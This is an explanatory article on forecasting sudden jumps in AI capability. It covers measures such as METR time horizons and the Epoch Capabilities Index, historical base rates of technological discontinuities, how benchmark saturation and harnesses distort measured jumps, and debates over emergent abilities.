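# Forecasting sudden jumps in AI capability: judging plausibility before and after the event

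## What a sudden capability jump is and why it looks different afterwards

A sudden jump in AI capability is a gain much larger than the earlier trend implied for the time it took. Forecasting such jumps is a small part of technology forecasting, and involves estimating how likely a jump is within some period, what might cause it and what would follow. Ordinary AI progress is easier to forecast because the main measures have risen regularly enough that extending the trend often gives a decent estimate. When a jump comes, that estimate is badly wrong. Jumps are also hard to judge fairly, because most people find one unlikely beforehand and many of the same people can explain a year later why it had to happen.

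### How people measure AI progress

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Once frontier models, the most capable models of the day, get nearly everything right, the benchmark can no longer separate a good model from a better one. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, reports that leading benchmarks often reach this point within two years of release. Forecasters therefore rely on two measures that remain useful somewhat longer.

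One is the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent. Length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR hires professionals to do most of the tasks and records how long they take. It then runs the AI system on the same tasks, fits a curve to show how the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and uses the curve to find the length at which the system succeeds half the time.

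The term "time horizon" misleads people because it refers to how long tasks take a person, not how long the system works alone. On tasks it completes, the system is typically several times faster than a person. The tasks are mostly self-contained jobs in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, so a two-hour horizon does not cover everything an office worker does in a morning. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

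The other measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score for each model that the research organisation Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks (41 in Epoch's description). Because many models have been tested on several of the same benchmarks, Epoch can work out which ones are harder and give more credit for doing well on them. The score has no unit. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a newer version of the method with better-justified estimates of uncertainty, which help in judging whether a new record is a real gain or noise.

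Trend extrapolation means extending the past line of such a measure into the future. METR's 2025 paper put the horizon of o3, then among the best models, at around 110 minutes, and found that the frontier horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, the horizon would reach about six hours a year later. *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)* (2026) gives 17 hours for April 2026, a year after METR added o3 to its chart. That is far above six hours, but close to the nearly 15 hours that a doubling every four months would have produced. The four-month figure is an assumption made here, but the METR paper had already said that the trend might have sped up since 2024. The 17-hour result is also uncertain, because METR calls its measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

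### Three things people call a jump

In the strict sense, a capability jump is a step above the trend. In an invented example, a household that saves 200 euros a month inherits 3,600 euros. Its balance jumps, then goes back to growing by 200 euros a month. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by the research group AI Impacts, measures a step by the years of past progress that would have produced the same gain. By that method, the inheritance is worth a year and a half of saving, and a step in computer chess in 2007 was worth a bit over five years of progress.

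Now suppose there is no inheritance, but a second wage lets the household save 500 a month from then on. This is an acceleration, a lasting rise in the rate of progress. If neither happens, the balance still grows by 200 a month until it covers the deposit on a flat, and the family moves out. This is a threshold crossing, in which steady progress passes a level where the consequences change abruptly.

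A year after the change, the household that inherited and the household with the second wage are both exactly 3,600 euros ahead of the old line, so it is impossible to distinguish them from their balances on that date alone. Doing so requires balances from the months in between or the months after.

AI forecasters faced this problem in the autumn of 2026. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record ECI of 174, above what the trend before OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra would have predicted. A point above the trend is consistent with either a step or an acceleration. METR investigated how much Anthropic's own AI systems were speeding up the company's research. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on the investigation (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that speeds up the development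 of better AI), METR found capabilities advancing roughly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a wide interval of about 1.3 to 3 times. The commentary argues that the whole trend line gets steeper once unreleased models are included, so a single step no longer fits the data. Using only public models, one can still make a case for a single step at the model called Mythos, with the same slope before and after. If the commentary is right, outsiders could mistake an acceleration for a jump because companies release only some of the models they build.

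An apparent acceleration may also come from how capability is measured. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the ECI to IQ, where a rise from 85 to 100 need not be the same gain in intelligence as a rise from 115 to 130. It suggests that the speed-up of 2024, visible in both the ECI and the time horizon, may come from a measurement fault that they share. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* goes further, using data from OpenAI and Google on AI in their own daily work. It finds much shorter time horizons there, and a widening gap between those horizons and the forecasts. A jump on a benchmark is therefore evidence, though fairly indirect, of a jump in useful capability.

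Threshold crossings pose a different problem because someone has to choose the threshold. One that Sarma and colleagues propose is AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own. They are rightly cautious about what would follow, because AI systems have already passed professional exams and saturated benchmarks that their designers expected to last for years, and no single milestone of that kind changed policy dramatically.

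### Forecasts, scenarios and probabilities

A forecast is a claim about the future that is precise enough to turn out true or false, usually with a probability. A scenario is a written sequence of possible future events linked by causes. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, starts from the models of that spring and continues through rapid gains and the automation of AI research. Many scenarios come without a probability, and readers then tend to supply their own.

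The base rate of an event is how often events of its kind have happened in a stated set of past cases. Suppose a river flooded a town in 4 of the last 40 winters. The base rate is 10 percent a winter, which is a sensible starting estimate before looking at this year's snow. AI Impacts considers the base rate of large steps extremely low across technologies. It has found no convincing argument for expecting more of them from AI, though it considers the question open.

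Calibration is the match between a forecaster's probabilities and what happens. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 10 percent chance, about one in ten of them occur. Checking this requires many forecasts with known outcomes. Writing in early 2026, Sarma and colleagues found no such record for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people). They also doubt that a good record on short, precise questions carries over to long, vague ones.

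Plausibility is how easily people can believe or imagine an account, and probability is how likely the account is to come true. Adding a detail often makes an account more plausible but can only make the account less probable, because one more thing has to happen. Psychologists call the failure to notice this the conjunction fallacy.

### Four continuations, one outcome

Suppose that in December 2026 a forecaster has to predict how frontier models will develop over the next year. The available evidence includes past benchmark results, spending plans and a few promising research papers. From this evidence, the forecaster outlines four possible paths and assigns each a probability. All four probabilities are assumed for this example.

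- 40 percent: progress continues at its present rate.
- 30 percent: progress slows.
- 20 percent: progress speeds up and stays faster, an acceleration.
- 10 percent: a single release lands far above the trend, a capability jump.

The year passes, and the jump happens.

The forecaster's 10 percent may have been the correct figure given what the forecaster knew in December, though many people would now say it was wrong. Events with a 10 percent chance happen one time in ten, and this may have been one of those times. Even the most likely outcome on the list, that progress would continue as before, had less than a 50 percent chance.

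A single jump gives some evidence of who forecasts well. It favours a forecaster who gave it a 30 percent chance over one who gave it 10 percent. It favours a pundit who gave it 95 percent still more strongly, even if that pundit says 95 percent about every dramatic event. Telling skill from luck therefore takes a series of forecasts.

The view of the evidence changes too. In December the research papers fitted all four branches, since promising papers appear in years when progress slows as well. After the jump a reviewer knows which branch came true and works backwards along it. One paper turns out to have contained the method behind the big release, and it becomes the cause. The other papers, which looked just as good in December and led nowhere, drop out of the story, and so do the reasons for expecting a slowdown. What remains is a clean line from the paper to the jump, and it is hard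 to look at that line and still feel the other 90 percent. (Experiments on hindsight bias find the same tendency to overstate, once an outcome is known, how predictable it was.)

However, a careless forecaster can use the same argument, because "I only said 10 percent" is a defence against almost any outcome. The forecaster may have missed a sign that should have raised the estimate to 25 percent. A record of the evidence and reasoning from December might show whether that happened, but the result alone cannot.

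### Who does this work, and what mistakes cost them

Forecasting panels, such as the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of AI experts, collect probabilities from many people. A panel loses credibility if its probabilities are too high or too low, but the people who acted on them suffer most of the harm. For scenario writers, the two kinds of error have different effects. If they leave out a jump that then happens, their readers won't have thought it through beforehand. If they vividly describe a jump that doesn't happen, readers may dismiss the next warning, which could be correct.

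Evaluators such as METR have to build their tests before they know how good the models will be. If they underestimate the models, they end up where METR was in May 2026, when it attached its warning about measurements above 16 hours. They can also overestimate the models and spend a great deal on tasks that every current model fails, which makes it hard to tell which model is ahead.

AI developers see their own models before anyone else does. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46 percent of research tasks of two to four hours on their own in October, up from 23 percent in March. OpenAI believes AI companies should have to track and publish such indicators. A developer that underestimates its next model may have it running before the safeguards are ready. Overestimating the model means holding back a useful product or tying up staff in protections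 against something it cannot do.

Governments have the most to lose from preparing too little or too much. Sarma and colleagues warn that preparing too little could lead to regulatory chaos and to dangerous capabilities being used without safeguards. Preparing too much diverts money from present problems and imposes compliance costs that big firms bear more easily than start-ups. They add that the harm from preparing too much is easy to underrate because nobody can count the innovations that people never pursued. They advise favouring measures that are useful whether or not a jump occurs, such as building expertise in evaluating AI systems, and spending less effort on debating exact probabilities. Defence planners similarly prepare for a conflict over Taiwan even if they think one is unlikely.

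That is reasonable for cheap, general measures, but for expensive ones the probability still matters. Suppose a plan costs 1 million euros and would save 20 million if a jump came. At a 10 percent chance of a jump, the expected saving is 2 million euros and the plan is worth its cost. At 4 percent, the expected saving is 800,000 euros and the plan is not worth it. A government could call both probabilities "low" and still need to know which one applied before deciding whether to fund the plan.

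A forecaster first chooses a measure, identifies the trend that a jump would have to exceed, and counts how often comparable jumps have happened. The forecaster then looks for causes and early signs before estimating a probability and checking it against how accurate earlier AI forecasts were. A scenario writer can then set out the conditions that make each sudden change in the scenario more likely, and ideally someone else tests whether the result is probable or only convincing. Once the outcome is known, a reviewer has to allow for hindsight bias, return to the original forecast, and separate what the forecaster missed from what nobody could have known.

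## Defining the jump and finding how often such jumps occur

Two people can agree in January that "AI capability will jump this year" and still disagree in December about whether it did. To prevent this, a forecaster has to choose, before the year begins, the measure, the earlier trend to compare against, the size of gain that counts as a jump, and the deadline. The choice of measure matters because the same release can be an enormous jump on one measure and an ordinary step on another.

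### Writing a question that someone can settle

Measuring a jump in years of earlier progress requires one correction when time has passed since the last value. As AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) explains, one has to subtract the years that really went by. In the group's example, a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year when a new development took it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress. Only five years had passed, so the development came 95 years early. As a formula:

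*jump in years = (new value − last value) ÷ gain per year − years since the last value*

To measure a jump in something that grows exponentially, one counts doublings instead of units. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, compares two Anthropic models on METR's time horizon. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, reached about 12 hours. That increase is about 1.26 doublings. If a doubling normally takes seven months, this is nearly nine months of progress, and Opus 4.6 came about six months early. If a doubling normally takes four months, it came only about two and a half months early. Both doubling times have supporters, so a forecaster who doesn't choose one in advance can more than double the measured size of the jump by choosing the longer one afterwards.

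A forecaster could ask, "Will any single model released in 2027 raise the ECI record by at least one year's progress more than the trend implies for the time since the previous record?" Suppose the trend is 15 points a year. The record in autumn 2026 was 174. If the next record comes three months after that one, the trend accounts for 3.75 points and a jump requires 15 more, so the model has to score at least 192.75. The rate, the one-year threshold, the three months and the deadline are all assumptions for this example.

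Measuring from the previous record, as AI Impacts does, also makes it harder to mistake an acceleration for a jump. If progress doubled to 30 points a year and a new record came every three months, each record would beat the old trend by 3.75 points, far short of 15.

The question should also specify which version of the index counts, since Epoch may recalculate it, and whether unreleased models count, since they can change the result. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR estimated the speed-up at Anthropic at 1.9 times on the company's own index, compared with a published figure of 1.7 that left out the newest internal models.

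Even a careful question can fail if the measure stops working before the deadline. On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast the longest time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20 percent chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20 percent chance of more than about 40. By March she already thought this much too conservative. The forecast was well specified, with a named measure, a date and a range. However, most of the range lies above 16 hours, where METR's measurements became unreliable, so nobody could have used that set of tasks to tell a result of 20 hours from one of 40.

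### AI Impacts' search through history

AI Impacts used the years-of-progress method to look for jumps in the history of technology. Its researchers collected candidates from their own knowledge, from online searches and from members of the public, whom they offered bounties. For each candidate they looked for a measure with usable historical data, such as the pounds of cotton one person could gin in a day. They decided whether the past trend was linear or exponential, sometimes splitting it into periods, and calculated how many years ahead of the trend each new data point came.

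A gain that came 10 to 100 years early counted as moderate, and one that came at least 100 years early counted as large. The researchers called a jump robust only if they judged the earlier trend clear enough that the new value lay well outside any plausible continuation of it.

Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reports results for 37 trends (the group's summary page counts 38). Ten events produced large robust jumps, from the Pyramid of Djoser in about 2650 BC to a new superconductor in 1987. Another five produced robust jumps of 10 to 100 years. Another 48 events beat the best guess at the trend by ten years or more, but Grace did not find them remarkable because the trends were so noisy, short or patchy. She expects errors in the details but would be surprised if the list of robust jumps gained or lost more than three entries.

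Nuclear weapons are the most dramatic case. The power of explosives relative to TNT rose from around 0.5 to around 2 over about a thousand years, then jumped to about 4,500 in 1945. AI Impacts estimates that this jump equaled roughly 7,000 years of progress, assuming explosives had been improving exponentially. Assuming linear improvement instead, the same rough figures give about three million years. The choice of measure also matters, because AI Impacts found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar.

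The steamship *Great Eastern* of 1858 weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. AI Impacts compared it with the trend in the size of British warships, which it used as a stand-in for all ships. The *Great Eastern* came around 400 years early if that trend is treated as exponential. But warship sizes had been following something closer to a hyperbola, a curve that rises ever faster and approaches infinity at a particular date, and on that curve the ship was only 11 to 13 years early. It was also a commercial failure whose owners never filled the holds, so a forecaster who correctly predicted the jump in ship size would have been wrong to infer a jump in useful shipping.

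The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, took about 16 hours, at around four times the average speed of the fastest liner. AI Impacts counts it as 351 years of progress in how fast a military payload could cross the Atlantic. Aircraft had been getting faster for 16 years, but this didn't show in the transatlantic record because none had the range for the crossing. Grace calculates that if the Wright brothers' 1903 aircraft had had the range, it would have been only about six years ahead of ships. The record jumped when aircraft gained enough range to make the crossing. Someone who tracked speed and range separately would have seen little sudden change.

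AI Impacts also examined two trends in AI and found no jump of more than ten years' progress in either. The first was the rating of the best chess program between 1984 and 2018. The second was the error rate in the main image recognition competition, which the neural network AlexNet cut in 2012, although that trend had only two earlier years of data.

Of the 38 trends on the summary page, 12 (32 percent) had at least one large robust jump. This share is not a good estimate of the chance that an ordinary technology contains one, because the researchers picked trends where they suspected a jump. AI Impacts therefore calls its frequency a loose upper bound for similar technologies. The bound is also loose because the group examined some trends for only a short part of their history and may have missed jumps elsewhere in them.

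### A less selective sample

To get closer to a real base rate, the forecaster Nuño Sempere took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, which nobody had compiled with jumps in mind. He read up on each, mostly on Wikipedia, and judged that 19 had a jump, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had not. Twelve of the jumps seemed big to him, which is 24 percent of the 50. He guessed that closer investigation would confirm a third of those as large and robust in AI Impacts' sense, which gave him 4 in 50, or roughly 10 percent.

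He then found that technologies with a big jump had taken an average of 88 years to reach it, counting from 1750 or the start of the technology, whichever was later. He therefore put the yearly chance of a jump at about 1 percent for a technology that jumps at some point. Multiplying 10 percent by 1 percent gives 0.1 percent a year. For AI he raised the two figures to 30 percent and 2 percent, which gives 0.6 percent a year, though he acknowledged that he had no principled way to choose them.

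Sempere's estimate of 0.1 percent a year depends heavily on counting from 1750. When he counted from the first mention of each technology instead, the average wait was 1,055 years, because people had imagined flying machines and made books for a very long time. That would cut the estimate tenfold, to about 0.01 percent. He had good reason to prefer the later start, since such jumps were rare before the Industrial Revolution.

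Sempere's readers disagreed about what the estimate meant. One thought the distinction between sudden and gradual progress almost useless, because anyone with enough archives and hindsight can find some measure that rose smoothly. This reader preferred to ask whether a change was sudden for the people who had to respond to it, and gave the example of large ships, which may have developed gradually in Europe but arrived suddenly in Tokugawa Japan. Sempere replied that he had not gone looking for smooth curves, and that if he had, his estimate of 24 percent would be too low.

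A member of AI Impacts compared the two lists. AI Impacts had studied seven of the technologies that Sempere considered plausible big jumps, and had found a large robust jump in three of them. That is 43 percent, somewhat more than the third Sempere had guessed, though seven cases are too few to settle the matter. The same person pointed out that Sempere's entries ranged from fields as broad as "robotics" to products as narrow as condoms. A broad field contains many technologies, so at least one of them may well jump even if jumps are rare. AI is arguably a broad field, so the higher figure might apply to AI as a whole and a much lower one to any particular use of it.

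Readers also argued about GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which Sempere had suggested might be a jump. One answered that its accuracy at predicting text had followed a known scaling law, a rule that relates a model's performance to the resources used to train it. Another agreed that GPT-3 was probably not a jump but objected to using text prediction as the test, because a model can be on trend at predicting text and far above trend at writing code. This reader argued that a jump on any strategically important measure would matter.

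### From a count to a probability

Converting a count of past jumps into a yearly rate requires choosing how many years of history the count covers. If each of AI Impacts' 37 trends covered 100 years, a figure used here only for illustration, ten large robust jumps in 3,700 trend-years would give a rate of 0.27 percent a year for each trend. The chance of at least one such jump on a given trend over five years would then be 1 − (1 − 0.0027)^5, or about 1.3 percent.

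The chance of a jump on any one measure in five years is only about 1.3 percent, but few people who worry about a jump in AI watch just one measure. Suppose, as two further assumptions, that a forecaster follows 20 measures and that they are independent of one another. The chance that none of them jumps in five years is then 0.987 to the 20th power, or about 76 percent, so the chance that at least one jumps is about 24 percent.

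A forecaster who named one measure in advance would have had a 1.3 percent chance of seeing it jump within five years. A commentator who waits five years and then looks for a measure that jumped will find one in about one case out of four, and its history will appear to lead up to the jump. The event seems more predictable than it was because the commentator has left out the 19 measures that had equally suggestive histories but did not jump.

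AI benchmarks are not independent, since a better model usually improves many scores at once. If all 20 measures always jumped together, the chance of seeing a jump would fall back to 1.3 percent, so the chance for correlated measures is between 1.3 and 24 percent. The calculation should also count jumps in trends rather than events, because one event can move several trends. The ten events produced 14 large robust jumps, and using 14 jumps in 38 trends raises the 24 percent to about 31. But AI Impacts' own average, which uses the real length of each trend, is only 0.1 percent a year, and using that rate lowers the chance to about 10 percent.

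Choosing between counting by year and counting by record is harder. AI Impacts calculates that, on average, 1.4 percent of new data points in a trend were large robust jumps. If we assume that an AI measure gets five new records a year, that suggests about a 7 percent chance of such a jump each year, roughly 70 times the rate from counting by year. The higher figure is probably too high for AI, though it is hard to say by how much. Historical records were often years apart, and a long gap in the data can make a period of fast progress look like a single jump.

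All of these rates describe jumps of at least 100 years, which are almost impossible in a fast-moving field when jumps are measured in years of progress. If the time horizon doubles every seven months, even ten years of progress means 17 doublings, or a roughly 145,000-fold increase. A model that could do five-hour tasks would have to do tasks that take one person around 360 years, assuming 2,000 working hours a year. One of Sempere's readers calculated that an AI project with ten thousand times the budget of its rivals, on the scale of the Manhattan Project, would have put computing power slightly less than four years ahead of its trend at the time. AI Impacts would not have counted that as even a moderate jump.

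The historical count therefore supports only the conclusion that jumps worth a century of progress at the old rate are rare, and that most technologies go for long periods without one. It gives little information about jumps worth six months or two years of AI progress, which might be large enough to catch a government unprepared. The record of AI releases is a better reference class for these smaller jumps, but the first difficulty in using it is choosing a scale on which to measure the releases.

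### One model on several scales

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based puzzle games without instructions. The player has to explore, guess the goal and plan how to reach it, and people can solve all of the games. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.5 percent. Less than six months later, GPT-6 Astra had the best score, 62.7 percent, using the foundation's Standard harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test and controls, among other things, what the model can remember.

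Progress sped up sharply on the percentage scale. However, a one-point gain is a larger relative change near 0 or 100 than near the middle. Going from 98 to 99 percent halves a model's errors, whereas going from 50 to 51 percent barely reduces them. Statisticians often convert such scores to odds, the share of success divided by the share of failure, and take the natural logarithm. Each additional point on this log-odds scale multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

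| Date in 2026 | Best score | Odds | Log-odds | Percentage points gained per month | Log-odds gained per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 0.5% | 0.005 | −5.29 | – | – |
| 24 July | 30.16% | 0.43 | −0.84 | 7.5 | 1.1 |
| 3 September | 62.7% | 1.68 | 0.52 | 24 | 1.0 |

The monthly figures assume that the first score dates from 25 March. The monthly gain in percentage points more than tripled, while the gain in log-odds hardly changed. This can happen because steady progress in log-odds produces an S-shaped curve in percentages, with a slow start and a steep middle.

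The two scales would have led to different forecasts. On 24 July, a forecaster who extended the percentage line to 3 September would have predicted about 40 percent and been shocked by Astra's score. One who extended the log-odds line would have predicted about 66 percent and found the score slightly disappointing.

Three points are too few to conclude that log-odds is the true scale. Any two points fit a straight line, so only the September score tests the fit. The ARC-AGI-3 score also depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people, so odds of 1.68 do not mean that Astra solved 1.68 games for each one it failed.

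Changing the harness can affect a score as much as months of progress. ARC Prize also tested Astra with what it calls a Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's internal reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long conversations. Astra scored 99.9 percent with this harness. The increase from 62.7 to 99.9 percent is 6.4 in log-odds, or about six months of progress at the pace in the table, although both results came out on the same day.

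OpenAI had found the same effect with its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score tripled when the company switched on retained reasoning and the condensing of long conversations (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). In one of the games, no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but Sol solved all six levels with OpenAI's harness. The better harness arguably measures the model's ability more accurately, but comparing an old score from one harness with a new score from the other will show a jump that no new model caused. Even within the Standard harness, Astra's score ranged from 38.6 percent at medium reasoning effort to 62.7 percent at maximum.

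On the ECI, Astra looks much more ordinary. Epoch AI gave GPT-5 a score of 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra 167 in September 2026, a gain of 17 points in about 13 months. Epoch's estimates of the recent trend are 14 to 15 points a year, which would have produced 15 or 16 points over that time. By this reckoning Astra was about a month ahead of schedule. (The calculation compares Astra with a line drawn from GPT-5, so it does not show how far Astra was ahead of the model that held the record just before it.)

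Claude Fable 5.2's later record of 174 departs further from the trend. It was seven points higher than Astra's and came at most three months later, when the trend would have added less than four. Depending on the exact date, the surplus is worth between about three and six months of progress, which is noticeable but below the one-year threshold in the example above. A single index also cannot show that a model has improved in some respects and worsened in others. In early December, thezvi wrote in *AI #197* that GPT-6.2 Astra, then the latest frontier model, was more intelligent than its predecessors but less useful in many ways.

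Measures closer to everyday work have moved more slowly. OpenAI estimates that its agents completed 13 percent of four-to-eight-hour research tasks in March 2026 and 35 percent in October. That is a gain of about 0.18 in log-odds a month, less than a fifth of the pace on ARC-AGI-3. Part of the difference may come from the tests themselves, because when all the tasks in a test are about equally hard, a model that can do one can soon do the rest. But part of it seems to be real, since *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* found a gap between OpenAI's daily work and METR's trend that widened from June to October.

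Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human working time. Difficulty did rise steadily over most of the range, but it hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. Raising an AI system's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains and look the same on METR's chart.

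Some of the apparent speed-up that many people date to 2024 could come from models crossing Fithian's easy stretch, where longer tasks were not much harder. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a horizon of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023) and about 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024). Most of that tenfold gain lies within the easy stretch.

### When a test runs out of hard tasks

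To measure a model's time horizon, METR needs some tasks the model can do and some it cannot. As Lee explains, Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which made it difficult to estimate the upper limit of the model's ability. The best estimate of its time horizon was 12 hours, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from about 5 to 66 hours.

If we treat the five-hour estimate for Opus 4.5 as exact and take a doubling every seven months as the old rate, that interval means Opus 4.6 could have been anywhere from two months behind the trend to almost two years ahead of it. A saturated test can therefore hide a real jump, or produce a false one if people read the central estimate and ignore the interval. Lee concluded in April that nobody could tell whether the acceleration of the preceding months was real or a statistical artefact.

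*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* describes a clearer case of a model that beat a forecast by an uncertain amount. The horizon here covers tasks that a model has to solve without writing out its intermediate reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT). Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had predicted that this horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. In September, Astra came close to solving their whole set of tasks. The researchers estimate that its horizon is between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. Astra would be more than three years early if its horizon is 30 minutes and a little over a year early if it is 8 minutes, so the forecast was too low in either case, but the size of the jump is uncertain.

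Converting scores to log-odds does not make a test a reliable measure of jumps once a model has nearly solved it. With the Provider Adapter harness, Astra scored 98.4 percent on ARC-AGI-3 at the second-highest level of reasoning effort and 99.9 percent at the level below that. The difference is only 1.5 percentage points, but on the log-odds scale it is 2.8, or almost three months of progress at the pace in the table. Such a large gain from less reasoning is not credible. Near the ceiling, a few lucky or unlucky moves can change the log-odds a lot.

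The usual remedy is to add harder tasks, but this changes the measure in the middle of the trend. When METR (2026) revised its tasks in January, adding longer ones and removing flawed ones, it acknowledged that the new horizons estimated a slightly different quantity from the old ones. The revision also changed the apparent rate of progress. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the revision, calculates that horizons were now growing about tenfold a year, whereas METR's earlier doubling time of seven months had implied a little more than threefold. A 2025 forecasting question about whether progress would speed up could therefore have had a different answer depending on which version of the tasks was used to settle it.

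METR's estimate of how fast AI time horizons double is more robust than its estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. METR treats those times as exact, even for tasks that only a few people tried or that no one completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent, and a consistent error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

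An error that shifts every model's horizon by the same factor doesn't change the ratios between models, so it cannot create a jump if all the scores come from the same analysis. Comparing last year's published figure with this year's could show a false jump, because the two may come from different analyses. ErnestScribbler also mentions a possible bias that the available data could not rule out. If METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, the times for those tasks would be too short, and the doubling time might be wrong.

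METR made a larger change on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, presented new evaluations of public models on abilities that matter for AI research, which the paper's full title also describes as getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on a report in MIT Technology Review, METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models did less well where the work called for judgement.

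METR, for instance, asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its own researchers scored the designs and found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results. One likely reason for the gap is that developers can train a model by rewarding correct answers when a computer can check them, as in coding and mathematics, but it is much harder to train a model this way to choose a research direction.

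Longer tasks should make it possible to rank the best models again, at least for a while. But having even one person do a task that takes several weeks is expensive, so METR has to estimate how long it would take, and the human times remain uncertain.

The years-of-progress method cannot measure the size of a first success on the judgement tasks, however, because a model that has never produced a useful evaluation has no trend and so no yearly gain to divide by. A forecaster can still ask whether METR's researchers will find at least one AI-designed evaluation useful by a given date, but crossing that threshold would not show whether the underlying ability had grown gradually or all at once.

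## Looking for causes and early signs of a jump

Large jumps have a low historical base rate. To justify a higher probability than that for AI, a forecaster needs a mechanism that could lift AI systems well above their trend, and preferably evidence that it is already operating. The usual candidates are abilities that appear abruptly as models grow, progress that ordinary tests miss, AI systems that speed up AI research, and new methods or resources that nobody has used yet.

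The forecaster also wants early signs, which are things that can be observed before a jump and are more likely if one is coming than if it is not. Many things people later remember as signs, such as promising papers, would fail this test.

### Abilities that appear abruptly with scale

Developers train a language model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge amount of text, and the model's loss measures how bad its predictions are. Loss falls smoothly as developers use more computing power, but scores on particular tasks sometimes stay flat for a long time and then rise suddenly. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They concluded that nobody could predict such abilities just by extrapolating from the results of smaller models. *Emergent Abilities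 in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, counts 137 emergent abilities in the 2022 paper's appendix.

One example is a test of simple arithmetic, such as adding three-digit numbers. GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and about 2 × 10^22 training operations. Google's LaMDA models needed 68 billion parameters and about 10^23 operations. A forecaster who used the jump in one family to predict the jump in the other would have got the timing badly wrong.

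Performance that stays flat as models grow can also be mistaken for a permanent limit. The Word in Context test asks models whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Given one worked example, even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance, and its developers suggested that its design or training objective might be the cause. But more scale was enough to raise performance. Google later trained PaLM, a model of the same general design, with about eight times as many operations as GPT-3, and it beat chance.

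Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, offered a less dramatic explanation. They suspected that the models were improving smoothly and that the scoring rule turned a smooth improvement into a jump. Suppose a task has L steps and a model gets each one right with probability p. If the steps are independent and the task counts only when every step is right, the model's accuracy is p^L. For a task with 20 steps:

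| Accuracy on each step | Chance of getting all 20 right |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 12% |
| 0.97 | 54% |

The second improvement is smaller than the first (7 points per step, compared with 10), but it adds 42 points to the final score, while the first adds only 11. Someone who saw only the right-hand column would think something remarkable had happened between the second model and the third.

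Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3 models doing arithmetic. When they counted how many digits were wrong, instead of marking the whole answer right or wrong, performance improved smoothly rather than jumping. They also wrote more test questions and found that even the small models were above chance. A short test can easily miss such low success rates. A model with a true success rate of 0.1 percent has about a 90 percent chance of scoring zero on 100 questions.

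Schaeffer and colleagues then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests from which many of the claimed abilities came. More than 92 percent of those abilities appeared under two scoring rules, one requiring an exact match and the other giving credit only if the model's top choice is correct. For LaMDA, the jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which measures how far a model's probabilities are from the right answer. They also produced new "emergent abilities" in image-processing networks by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

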